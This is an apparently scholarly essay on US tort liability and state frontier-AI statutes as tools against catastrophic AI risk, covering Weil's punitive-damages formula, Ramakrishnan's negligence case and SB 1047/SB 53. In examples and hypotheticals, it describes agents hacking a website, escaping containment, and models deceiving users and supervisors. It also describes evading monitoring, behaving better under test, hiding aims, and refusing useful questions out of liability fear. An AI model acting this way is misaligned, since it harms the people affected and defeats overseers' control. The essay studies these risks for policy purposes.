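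Federal policy also favours the developers. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and his administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of helping China. A president's preference does not override state law, but a federal statute could. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given the job of regulating those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which the Court considered better equipped than judges. Congress has given no agency comparable authority over frontier models.

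The developers could also object that a Florida judge should not control research in California. That objection is weaker against the nonprofits, because they sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### What alignment research adds to the companies' warnings

A judge doesn't need an alignment paper to learn that Amodei thinks AI could go very badly. But his estimate doesn't help a judge choose which training run to stop or decide what a developer should have to show before resuming.

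Research bears more directly on the nonprofits' claim that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems. If an executive concedes this in an interview, the company's lawyers can later call it a loose remark. It would be much harder for them to dismiss published tests from several groups showing how each of the main safeguards fails. Research can also help the developers. A study showing that a monitor catches nearly all escape attempts would support an order requiring that monitor and weaken the case for stopping development altogether.

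Outside researchers may also find incidents that a company has not disclosed. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, according to Condon. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In court, Transluce would have to explain how it traced the agents, and an executive's general warning about AI would not show where they came from.

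The claimants most need research on the link between today's incidents and a catastrophe. A defence lawyer could cite *Joiner*, the case about the infant mice, against an expert who reasons from a website break-in to human extinction. Researchers could narrow the gap between the two by measuring how often agents ignore restrictions, and whether this becomes more or less common as models become more capable. A finding that it becomes less common would help the developers.

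A court also has to write an order that a company can follow, because violating it is contempt. The eight states' condition, that self-improving models be aligned with human values, would be very hard to enforce, since researchers have no agreed test for it. A condition about containment is easier to measure. If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no escape, there is 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below roughly

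3 / *n*.

If agents completed 3,000 trials without an escape, that would show that they escape in fewer than about one task in 1,000. A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still have nearly 1,000 escapes a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials without an escape. Both estimates assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test, which alignment researchers have good reason to doubt.

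A judge who found such figures unconvincing could still follow the bacteria case and halt one kind of training until independent researchers had assessed it. The developer would then have a strong financial reason to give the researchers the access they needed.

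## Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge developers for catastrophic risk

The states and nonprofits seeking injunctions want judges to act before a catastrophe because a lawsuit afterwards may be useless. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A smaller disaster could still destroy the courts, or leave the developer and its insurers owing far more than they have. A company that expects to pay only for ordinary accidents has too little financial reason to prevent disasters on this scale.

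Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts add punitive damages when an accident is small enough for the developer to pay for but suggests that something much worse could have happened. These damages would reflect the catastrophic risk the developer took. Weil would also make developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous systems and require them to buy insurance. Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave in February 2026, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists the same three elements.

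### Losses that nobody could pay for

Weil calls these losses "practically non-compensable". In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said the largest insurance policies cover about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would pay for about 1,000 deaths. His paper assumes insurance could cover up to $1 trillion, but he considers the real limit an open question.

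The rules on damages for death make the problem worse. In almost every state, relatives can claim for what they lost and the estate can claim for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can claim for the value of the life to the person who lost it. Weil points out that, taken literally, these rules would set the compensation for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doubts that judges would apply them that literally, but he still wants legislatures to change them.

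### The formula

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The company was lucky that the harm was limited, because when it released the system it could not have been confident that any deception would stop at a drug trial.

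Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages, S, that each claimant would receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. The jury would calculate it by multiplying the probability of each possible catastrophe by its cost and adding up the results. CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. CP / CT is therefore the claimant's share of that compensable harm.

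EP and EA measure how much precautions against accidents also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the claimant's kind of injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this figure across all the compensable harms. The last fraction therefore puts more of the charge on accidents whose prevention would also do more to reduce the catastrophic risk.

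Suppose a developer releases a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss, N, is $80 billion. Suppose also that the model's expected compensable harm, CT, is $2 billion. For an accident of average relevance, where EP equals EA, the developer pays $40 in punitive damages for each dollar of ordinary harm. An accident that does $100 million of damage therefore costs the developer that $100 million plus $4 billion in punitive damages.

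The result depends heavily on the probability.

| Chance of extinction | Expected loss (N) | Punitive damages per dollar of harm | Added cost of a $100m accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $80m | $0.04 | $4m |
| 1 in 10 million | $8bn | $4 | $400m |
| 1 in 1 million | $80bn | $40 | $4bn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800bn | $400 | $40bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8tn | $4,000 | $400bn |

The amount added also depends on the type of accident. With an EA of 0.5, a $100 million accident would add $8 billion if the model deceived its monitors (EP of 1), but $800 million if it only got a medical fact wrong (EP of 0.1).

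Weil is not consistent about CT. He defines it as expected harm, but then suggests that a jury could use the harm the system has actually done, which would make the developer pay too little. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the system had a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. If CT is the actual harm of $10 million, each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in total. But if such an accident had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Using expected harm corrects the error by reducing CT to $1 million, which raises the total award to $20 billion. A judge would find it very hard to uphold that award in a case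 about $10 million of injuries.

Either version would make a few injured people extremely rich. Weil's paper considers diverting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

The punitive damages depend on the claimant winning the case, and Weil thinks negligence will often be too hard to prove. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so a claimant may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury. He adds that courts seldom ask whether a risky activity was worth doing. If a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was necessary or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

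Weil would use an old form of strict liability that covers abnormally dangerous activities. These are uncommon activities that carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. His examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a neighbour keeping a pet tiger and someone blasting with dynamite nearby. He thinks courts could add training and releasing unpredictable AI systems to this category without departing far from existing law, though he doesn't expect them to do so unprompted.

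The doctrine fits AI developers imperfectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts hesitate to extend it to new activities and seldom use it to hold a manufacturer strictly liable after a dangerous object has left its possession. Ramakrishnan adds that under one influential statement of the law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. Frontier development is uncommon now, but the argument that it qualifies will weaken as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities.

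The insurance requirement would need legislation. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the amount of cover to match, first for training and then for release. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor set aside enough of its own money could not go ahead. The requirement would also help determine which harms count towards N in the formula. Weil would start by assuming that insurers will cover relatively little. If a developer showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would apply to harm up to that amount, and only larger harms would count towards N.

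Insurers may not be willing to cover catastrophic risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could influence developers more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit. But they warn that insurers usually insist on a cap on coverage, may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe, and may be worse at supervising their customers than people assume. Anthropic has given its investors a similar warning about insurers.

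### What Weil asks of safety researchers

Juries already estimate compensation for injuries, so Weil asks technical researchers for help with the other terms, starting with N. He suggests that evaluators list the routes by which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the model is capable of it, and another the probability that a capable model would take it. Multiplying these two probabilities by the harm for each route, then adding the results, gives a minimum for N, because evaluators will have missed some routes. He says METR and Apollo Research, another group that tests models for dangerous behaviour, could do this.

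Very small probabilities are hard to test for. Suppose there is a one-in-100 chance that a model is capable of a certain attack and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would carry out the attack if it could, for a combined probability of one in a million. By the 3 / *n* rule for escape tests, evaluators would need about 30,000 trials without an attack to show that the chance of a capable model attacking is no higher than one in 10,000. With only 3,000 such trials, the upper limit would be one in 1,000, and a jury that used that limit as its estimate would make the award ten times as large.

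The estimate must reflect what a reasonable developer would have concluded when it trained or released the model. Evaluators may use an accident to decide which routes to examine, but *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* warns them not to raise or lower their probabilities because of it. They may find this difficult because they will already know how the system failed when they start.

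Weil also asks for research on which precautions would have reduced the risk of both the accident and the catastrophe. For instance, he asks how much the catastrophic risk would fall if a developer spent $1 million to reduce a particular kind of accident by 20 per cent. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, thought that many approaches to AI governance need estimates of risk, but that researchers might not already be working on this question.

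Experiments could partly answer this question. Researchers could train a model not to deceive people in drug trials, then test whether it also deceives people less in unrelated tasks. If it did, that would support a high value of EP for the drug-trial accident. If the model had only learned to recruit patients honestly, EP would be low. But the link from ordinary deception to an attempt to seize power would still rest on judgement, which leaves it open to the objection in *Joiner*.

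### Constitutional limits

Weil considers the punitive damages the hardest part of his plan to enact. Courts now award them only for malice or recklessness, a much higher bar than ordinary negligence. He would drop that requirement, a change also implied by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's work on deterrence. They argued that punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes liability. Courts did not follow their advice, and Weil told AXRP that he does not expect courts to adopt his proposal either. State legislatures could change the rule, but he concedes that they almost never make it easier to sue.

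The US Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court overturned a punitive award of $145 million where compensation was $1 million, and held that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be acceptable. Weil's formula gives a multiple of 40 for the one-in-a-million risk and 200 for his own drug-trial example.

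Weil says that some precedents allow punitive damages that are high multiples of compensatory damages. One of them, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), also supports his reasoning. The Supreme Court let stand a $10 million punitive award where compensatory damages were only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the claimant. A jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. On that reading, a claimant could count a one-in-a-million chance of her own death, valued at $10, but not the danger to the rest of humanity.

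Weil replies that a statute would give companies fair warning, which is one of the Court's concerns. That would help justify a high multiple, but it does not answer the objection about people who are not parties to the case. A legislature might do better to make the developer pay the extra money to the state as a penalty, though the ban on excessive fines would then apply.

### Bankruptcy and disagreement over the odds

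Weil's method replaces a small chance of a bill the company could not pay with a larger chance of one it can. This stops working if the new bill is also too large, because once an award would bankrupt the company, increasing it has no further effect. At a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, the award for the $100 million accident rises by $40 billion, and at one in 10,000 it rises by $400 billion. The proposal therefore adds the least deterrence for the most dangerous models, unless insurers or regulators stop the release.

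Another way to find the money would be to make competitors share the cost. Under "shared residual liability", a proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), each frontier company would pay part of the cost of the others' catastrophic failures, so it would gain by giving them its alignment tools and publishing safety research. The plan would enlarge the pool of money, but it still could not compensate anyone for extinction. Competition law may also be an obstacle, and Weil would support exemptions for companies that share alignment research.

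Developers also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. An executive who thinks the risk is negligible will not expect to pay damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that the companies most eager to release models will be those that judge their own models safest, even if that judgment is irrational. Weil accepts this as a criticism of liability alone and relies on the insurance requirement to answer it, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk.

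Juries would disagree too. Weil expects each side to call experts, and thinks that rough estimates will do as long as juries do not err systematically in one direction. But when estimates differ by factors of ten, errors that look evenly balanced can still make the average award too high. Suppose the true chance is one in a million and three juries put it at one in 10 million, one in a million and one in 100,000. Their awards for the $100 million accident would be $400 million, $4 billion and $40 billion. The average is $14.8 billion, almost four times the correct $4 billion.

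The economist Robin Hanson earlier proposed a more rigid formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. It uses a checklist of ways an AI system might become catastrophically dangerous, and damages rise steeply with each item that applies. Weil thinks the items, such as whether a system improves itself, are often matters of degree, and he sees no good reason to weigh them equally. He would welcome a simpler approximation to his own formula if researchers found a good one. Until they do, developers and insurers will struggle to predict what an accident would cost them.

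### The incentive to suppress small accidents

A developer could avoid the punitive damages by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. After a worrying test result, for example, it could cheaply train the model not to repeat that particular failure, which would probably leave the underlying problem in place. Weil would prefer the company to retrain the model more thoroughly or wait until researchers understand the problem. He hopes liability will strengthen the position of employees who argue for either approach.

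The formula provides some protection. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a developer can't lower its expected punitive damages by preventing small accidents alone unless it eliminates them entirely. If the developer with the one-in-a-million model halves its expected ordinary harm to $1 billion and leaves N at $80 billion, each remaining dollar of harm carries $80 in punitive damages instead of $40, so the expected total is still $80 billion.

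In practice, bankruptcy would make the protection fail earlier. If expected ordinary harm fell to $10 million, a $100 million accident would carry $800 billion in punitive damages. No court could collect that, so the developer would escape most of the charge.

In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil gives another answer, that punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The formula does not contain that limit. It compares an accident with the average accident, so developers would still pay the full charge even if no small accident had much to do with the catastrophe. That might not matter if juries could estimate N well, since a developer could then reduce the charge by lowering N directly. Otherwise, the charge would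 mostly discourage small accidents.

Weil accepts that his plan has a weakness. It depends on companies expecting what he calls warning shots, which are accidents that reveal a dangerous system before it does something far worse. The accidents need not happen, because expecting them is enough to change companies' behaviour. But a system capable enough to hide its aims until it could succeed might give no warning, and in that case Weil would want other policies.

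### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan shares Weil's concern about catastrophe but thinks strict liability is the wrong way to address it. He mainly objects that developers capture only part of the benefit their models create but would pay for all the harm under strict liability, so they would hold back useful abilities. If a model taught programming so well that one student became a successful hacker, few people would want the developer to pay for his thefts simply because its model taught him. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused advice about a common medicine would make its model refuse too many questions from people who need the answer.

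Weil responds that governments can subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about a particular answer, because the developer would still save money by making the model refuse. A subsidy that fixed this would have to reward specific capabilities in specific circumstances, which no legislature is likely to attempt.

Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid some of these results, but courts would have to decide which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid without human help presumably does. It is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in software does, especially if the software is simple. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, as it already does in negligence cases. Defenders also need models that find flaws, and strict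 liability gives developers no credit for the attacks these models help prevent.

The two scholars disagree most directly about whether releasing a model can be negligent in itself. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law cannot cover harm from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", because there is no precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that the developer could have declined to release the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

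Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing on this point, at least where the evidence of danger is strong. But a claimant would have to persuade a jury that the model as a whole was not worth releasing. That is a much harder case to make than one about a missing filter, and judges might not let a jury decide it.

Ramakrishnan's point that negligence still gives developers a reason to take extra care when they could become insolvent also counts against strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, it has some reason to choose the safer way, because a jury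 might then find it not liable.

This objection is strong against strict liability alone but weaker against Weil's whole plan. The more dangerous release has an expected loss of $50 billion, compared with $10 billion for the other, so the punitive damages after a near miss would be five times as high.

Suppose the developer with the one-in-a-million model could take a precaution that would cut both the model's ordinary and its catastrophic risk by a tenth, averting $8.2 billion in expected harm. The table compares the developer's incentives, assuming that juries estimate the risks correctly, count the catastrophic risk when deciding what reasonable care required, and award damages the developer can pay.

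| Rule | Expected saving to the developer from the precaution | Worth $1bn? | Worth $3bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0.2bn | no | no |
| Negligence, strict on causation | at most $0.2bn | no | no |
| Negligence, lenient on causation | $2bn | yes | no |
| Strict liability with Weil's punitive damages | $8.2bn | yes | yes |

Negligence does well in the third row because a developer that omits the precaution pays for all $2 billion of ordinary harm, while one that takes it pays nothing. But this works only if courts do not require each claimant to prove that the precaution would have prevented her injury, which would be very difficult for a precaution that stops one accident in ten. Even then, the developer will not spend more than $2 billion, however much catastrophic risk it could remove.

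Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law to help claimants. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the claimant could reach a jury on that alone, without expert evidence about what the developer should have done. Negligence law already has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, for accidents that do not usually happen unless someone was careless. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests defining such a malfunction either as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behavior that defies a clear expectation of safety.

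Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care, so that a developer could be liable when its carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer. These changes would remove much of Weil's reason for preferring strict liability, because in the clearest cases claimants would no longer need to identify the precaution the developer failed to take. They would help less when a model works as intended and a criminal misuses it. They also would not charge developers for the catastrophic risk itself, which Ramakrishnan would address through regulation.

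### Tort law or regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues see tort law as a supplement to regulation. They think it can fill the gap until legislators act, and then give companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Hundreds of courts are also harder for an industry to influence than one agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Tort law does little about harms such as election interference, and if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A regulator can also require precautions against a disaster whose damages no company could pay.

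Weil's proposal relies mainly on liability. He argues that developers understand their systems much better than regulators do, so the law should make them responsible for the results and let them work out how to achieve safety. A regulator can require established precautions but has no good way to make a company discover new ones. To decide how strict a rule should be, regulators must also estimate catastrophic risk before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury will have evidence of how a system failed.

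That addresses the complaint that liability needs too much information, but not the concern about timing. If a jury's estimate is too low, the court can raise the next award, but only if the mistake did not lead to a catastrophe. Because courts are slow, Weil argues that legislatures should announce the liability rules in advance, so that even before anyone has sued, companies expect to have to pay.

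The law scholar Kevin Frazier objects that the norms of AI development are too new for tort law to rely on. Weil (2025) disagrees in *The Case for AI Liability*. The objection is stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because only negligence requires a standard of care.

In practice, Weil's proposal is closer to regulation than it first appears. His insurance requirement needs a regulator to assess each model's capabilities and set the amount of cover, and he admits that this is partly regulation. He also accepts that liability cannot deal with every danger. If one company publishes a model that helps Chinese competitors catch up, and a rival then rushes out an unsafe model, no court will hold the first company responsible. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) adds that many governments are immune from suit and that officials respond more to political pressure than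 to financial loss. His plan would therefore achieve little if a government took over the leading developers.

By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that advance regulation was urgently needed. He argues that liability discourages companies from investigating risks and can also make a failing company more reckless. A developer that already faces a ruinous claim has little left to lose, so it may race ahead with a dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil's punitive damages could make this worse by creating more ruinous claims.

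Ramakrishnan also suggests laws that would strengthen liability. One would impose extra damages on a developer that caused harm without having employed independent evaluators. Another could make a developer's directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the developer had left out a precaution that at least one comparable company used and that could plausibly have prevented the harm. This would turn the barge owners' best argument in *The T.J. Hooper*, that one towing line already supplied radios, into a statutory rule. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* emphasises that tort law differs considerably between states. Weil also sees an opportunity in this variation, since he thinks his punitive damages would achieve a lot even if only one state adopted them.

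### How much each rule depends on research into precautions

Ordinary negligence claims depend the most on alignment research, because the claimant usually argues that the developer failed to take a precaution. Weil thinks this also limits what negligence can achieve, since courts will mostly require developers to follow established practices.

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, the same research would matter more to the defence. A claimant could reach the jury with the chat log alone. The developer would then want studies showing that it had used the best available methods, or that no known method would have worked. Claimants would still need research on precautions to rebut this evidence, and to make their case when the model did not obviously malfunction.

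Under strict liability, alignment research is largely irrelevant to whether the developer must pay, much as the asbestos makers' knowledge was in *Beshada*. The claimant still has to prove causation, but not that anyone could have prevented the harm. However, developers would have a stronger reason to pay for research on new safeguards, because any safeguard that cost less than the accidents it prevented would save them money, even if no competitor used it. They would have less reason to publish that research, except under a scheme such as shared residual liability.

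Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, alignment research becomes relevant again when the jury decides how much the developer owes. The jury would need to know whether a precaution such as a filter reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and by how much compared with other precautions, which few safety evaluations try to measure. A paper showing that the filter blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests would not establish this.

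Regulators need the research earliest, since they must choose a precaution before the harm occurs. They can act on weaker evidence than a claimant needs, because they do not have to prove what caused a particular injury. But if they choose badly, every developer has to follow the mistaken rule until regulators change it.

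## American bills and laws that define reasonable care

Legislators can settle in advance some of what judges and juries would otherwise decide after an injury. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on frontier AI developers, but the governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans but leave courts to decide what reasonable care is.

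### The duty in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol. It would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk after training, and would have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

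The bill listed four "relevant but not conclusive" considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison with other companies would have put the barge owners' argument about the one line with radios into a statute. An expert could most easily have used published research to assess how rigorous the investigation was, by showing the court which tests were available and what they would have found.

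Only the state's attorney general would have gained a new power to sue over unsafe models. The remedies would have included damages, punitive damages and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training. Injured people would have kept any existing claims.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, 2024). His veto message objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. These objections don't fully explain his decisions, because exactly a year later he signed a law that also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power and also ignores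 where they are used. Unlike the vetoed bill, the new law had no duty of reasonable care, and its penalties were much smaller.

### What the states enacted instead

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it tests for catastrophic risk and responds to the results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The legislature mentions due care only in the bill's findings, where it writes that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

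The California legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version pending in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps that penalty at $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

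Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the notable difference from California and New York.

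None of these laws gives an injured person a promising basis for a lawsuit. Illinois's act expressly creates no private right of action. In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, though employees can sue if a developer punishes them for reporting dangers. New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and lawyers generally read it as giving injured people no claim.

California's Unfair Competition Law may provide another way to enforce SB 53. A nonprofit that had lost money because a developer ignored its own framework could seek an injunction over the breach of SB 53, as the claimant in *Stop Youth Addiction* did over cigarette sales to children. The developer would argue that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53, but the text reserves only the recovery of penalties to the attorney general.

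The California and Illinois laws both state that the duties they impose are in addition to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies. A developer that complies can therefore still lose a negligence case.

### Frameworks, incident reports and audits as evidence

A framework can show a jury which dangers the developer considered and which precautions it thought workable. SB 53 also helps claimants prove custom, because the legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national compliance standard. If so, a frontier developer anywhere in the country would struggle to explain why it had no framework. The laws would be less help to a claimant trying to show that a particular framework was too weak, since they list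 topics to cover and leave the content to the company.

Incident reports could prove when a developer learned of a danger. If a model escaped its developer's control and injured someone in March, and it happened again in June, the March report would make it very hard for the developer to argue that the second accident was unforeseeable. Journalists cannot get the reports through public-records requests, but California's public-records law does not restrict what the parties to a lawsuit can demand from each other.

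However, the definition of an incident is narrow, so developers do not have to report an alarming result in an alignment experiment. Two of the four categories require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

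The Illinois audits will help show what a developer failed to do. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, along with the developer's reasons. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor verifies compliance, and a developer can comply with a poor framework. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careful enough.

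A claimant can normally use a framework as evidence against the developer that wrote it, because it is the developer's own statement. An audit report is someone else's statement, so the claimant may have to call the auditor as a witness before the jury can see it.

### Breaking a statute, a standard or a promise

States differ on whether violating a statute proves negligence. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume negligence if the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. New York's highest court explained in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001) that violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence in itself. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is initial evidence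 of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it acted reasonably.

The new laws don't fit these rules well. A court normally adopts a fixed rule from a statute, such as a speed limit. A duty to follow one's own framework requires different things of different companies, so a judge might decide that it sets no common standard to adopt.

Technical standards from private or government bodies carry no such presumption unless a legislature or regulator adopts them. A claimant presents them, usually through an expert, as evidence of what careful developers do.

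A company's broken promise can be evidence of negligence even without a statute. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), about a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules are admissible to show what due care requires. New York restricts such evidence more. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), an audience member was hurt when another, who had Parkinson's disease, fell on her in the dark. The opera house had told its ushers to escort latecomers with torches. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule that requires more than reasonable care is not evidence of negligence.

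### A promised test that the developer skipped

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco states in its framework that it will test before each release whether the model can break into industrial control systems. The test costs $2 million. The developer skips it as a launch date approaches. Three months later, a criminal runs the model as an unsupervised agent, and it takes over the controls of a water plant in California. Sixty people are seriously poisoned.

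The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaching the framework. That is half the cost of the test, so the penalty alone would not have made the test worth running. Lawsuits by the sixty victims could cost far more.

The victims would first have to persuade the court that the developer owed them a duty despite the criminal's part in the attack, a question that is still undecided in the shooting cases. To prove breach, they would use the framework as evidence under *Dillenbeck*. They could also ask for the statutory presumption, since SB 53 was meant to prevent unsupervised cyberattacks that seriously injure more than 50 people. If only ten people had fallen ill, a judge might decide that this was a different kind of harm and refuse the presumption, but the framework would still be admissible. If the presumption did apply, the developer would struggle to rebut it by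 citing a launch date.

In a New York court, the developer could rely on *Gilson* and argue that its promise went beyond reasonable care. The victims would then need evidence from outside the framework, such as evidence that two competitors ran a similar test or that published work had shown the test's value.

Causation is harder. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the test would have revealed the ability, a 90 per cent chance that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and a 60 per cent chance that the safeguard would have stopped this attack. The chance that the skipped test would have prevented the poisoning is

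0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 43 per cent.

This is below the usual standard of more than 50 per cent. If a study showed that the safeguard stops 75 per cent of such attacks, the figure would rise to 54 per cent and the victims could win.

The wording of the promise matters as much. If the framework had committed the developer to withhold any model that failed the test, and there was a 90 per cent chance of the developer keeping its word, the figure would be 72 per cent. It would be lower if the criminal could have used another company's model. A stronger promise therefore makes causation easier to prove when the developer breaks it.

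A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer's framework should promise only to test "as appropriate". SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it requires developers to describe their approach but doesn't require any particular test. SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check. Under SB 53, a developer can also remove a promised test from its framework before launch, but it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. That would give a claimant a dated explanation to show the jury.

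### Whether the NIST framework already creates a duty

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Both are voluntary, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that they still carry legal force. This is because courts measure negligence by reasonable practice, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, and the NIST documents are a respected account of it that many interested groups helped to write. One of the supplement's suggestions is to "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that frontier developers must document their testing and risk decisions, including such a plan, and that a company without one would be liable for any damages that follow. They note that many developers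 appear to have no such plan, and infer that those companies are already in breach.

The first half of the argument is sound. An expert may cite NIST's guidance to a jury, and a developer that has publicly warned of catastrophe cannot easily argue that it had no need to plan for one. But the conclusion is too strong in several ways.

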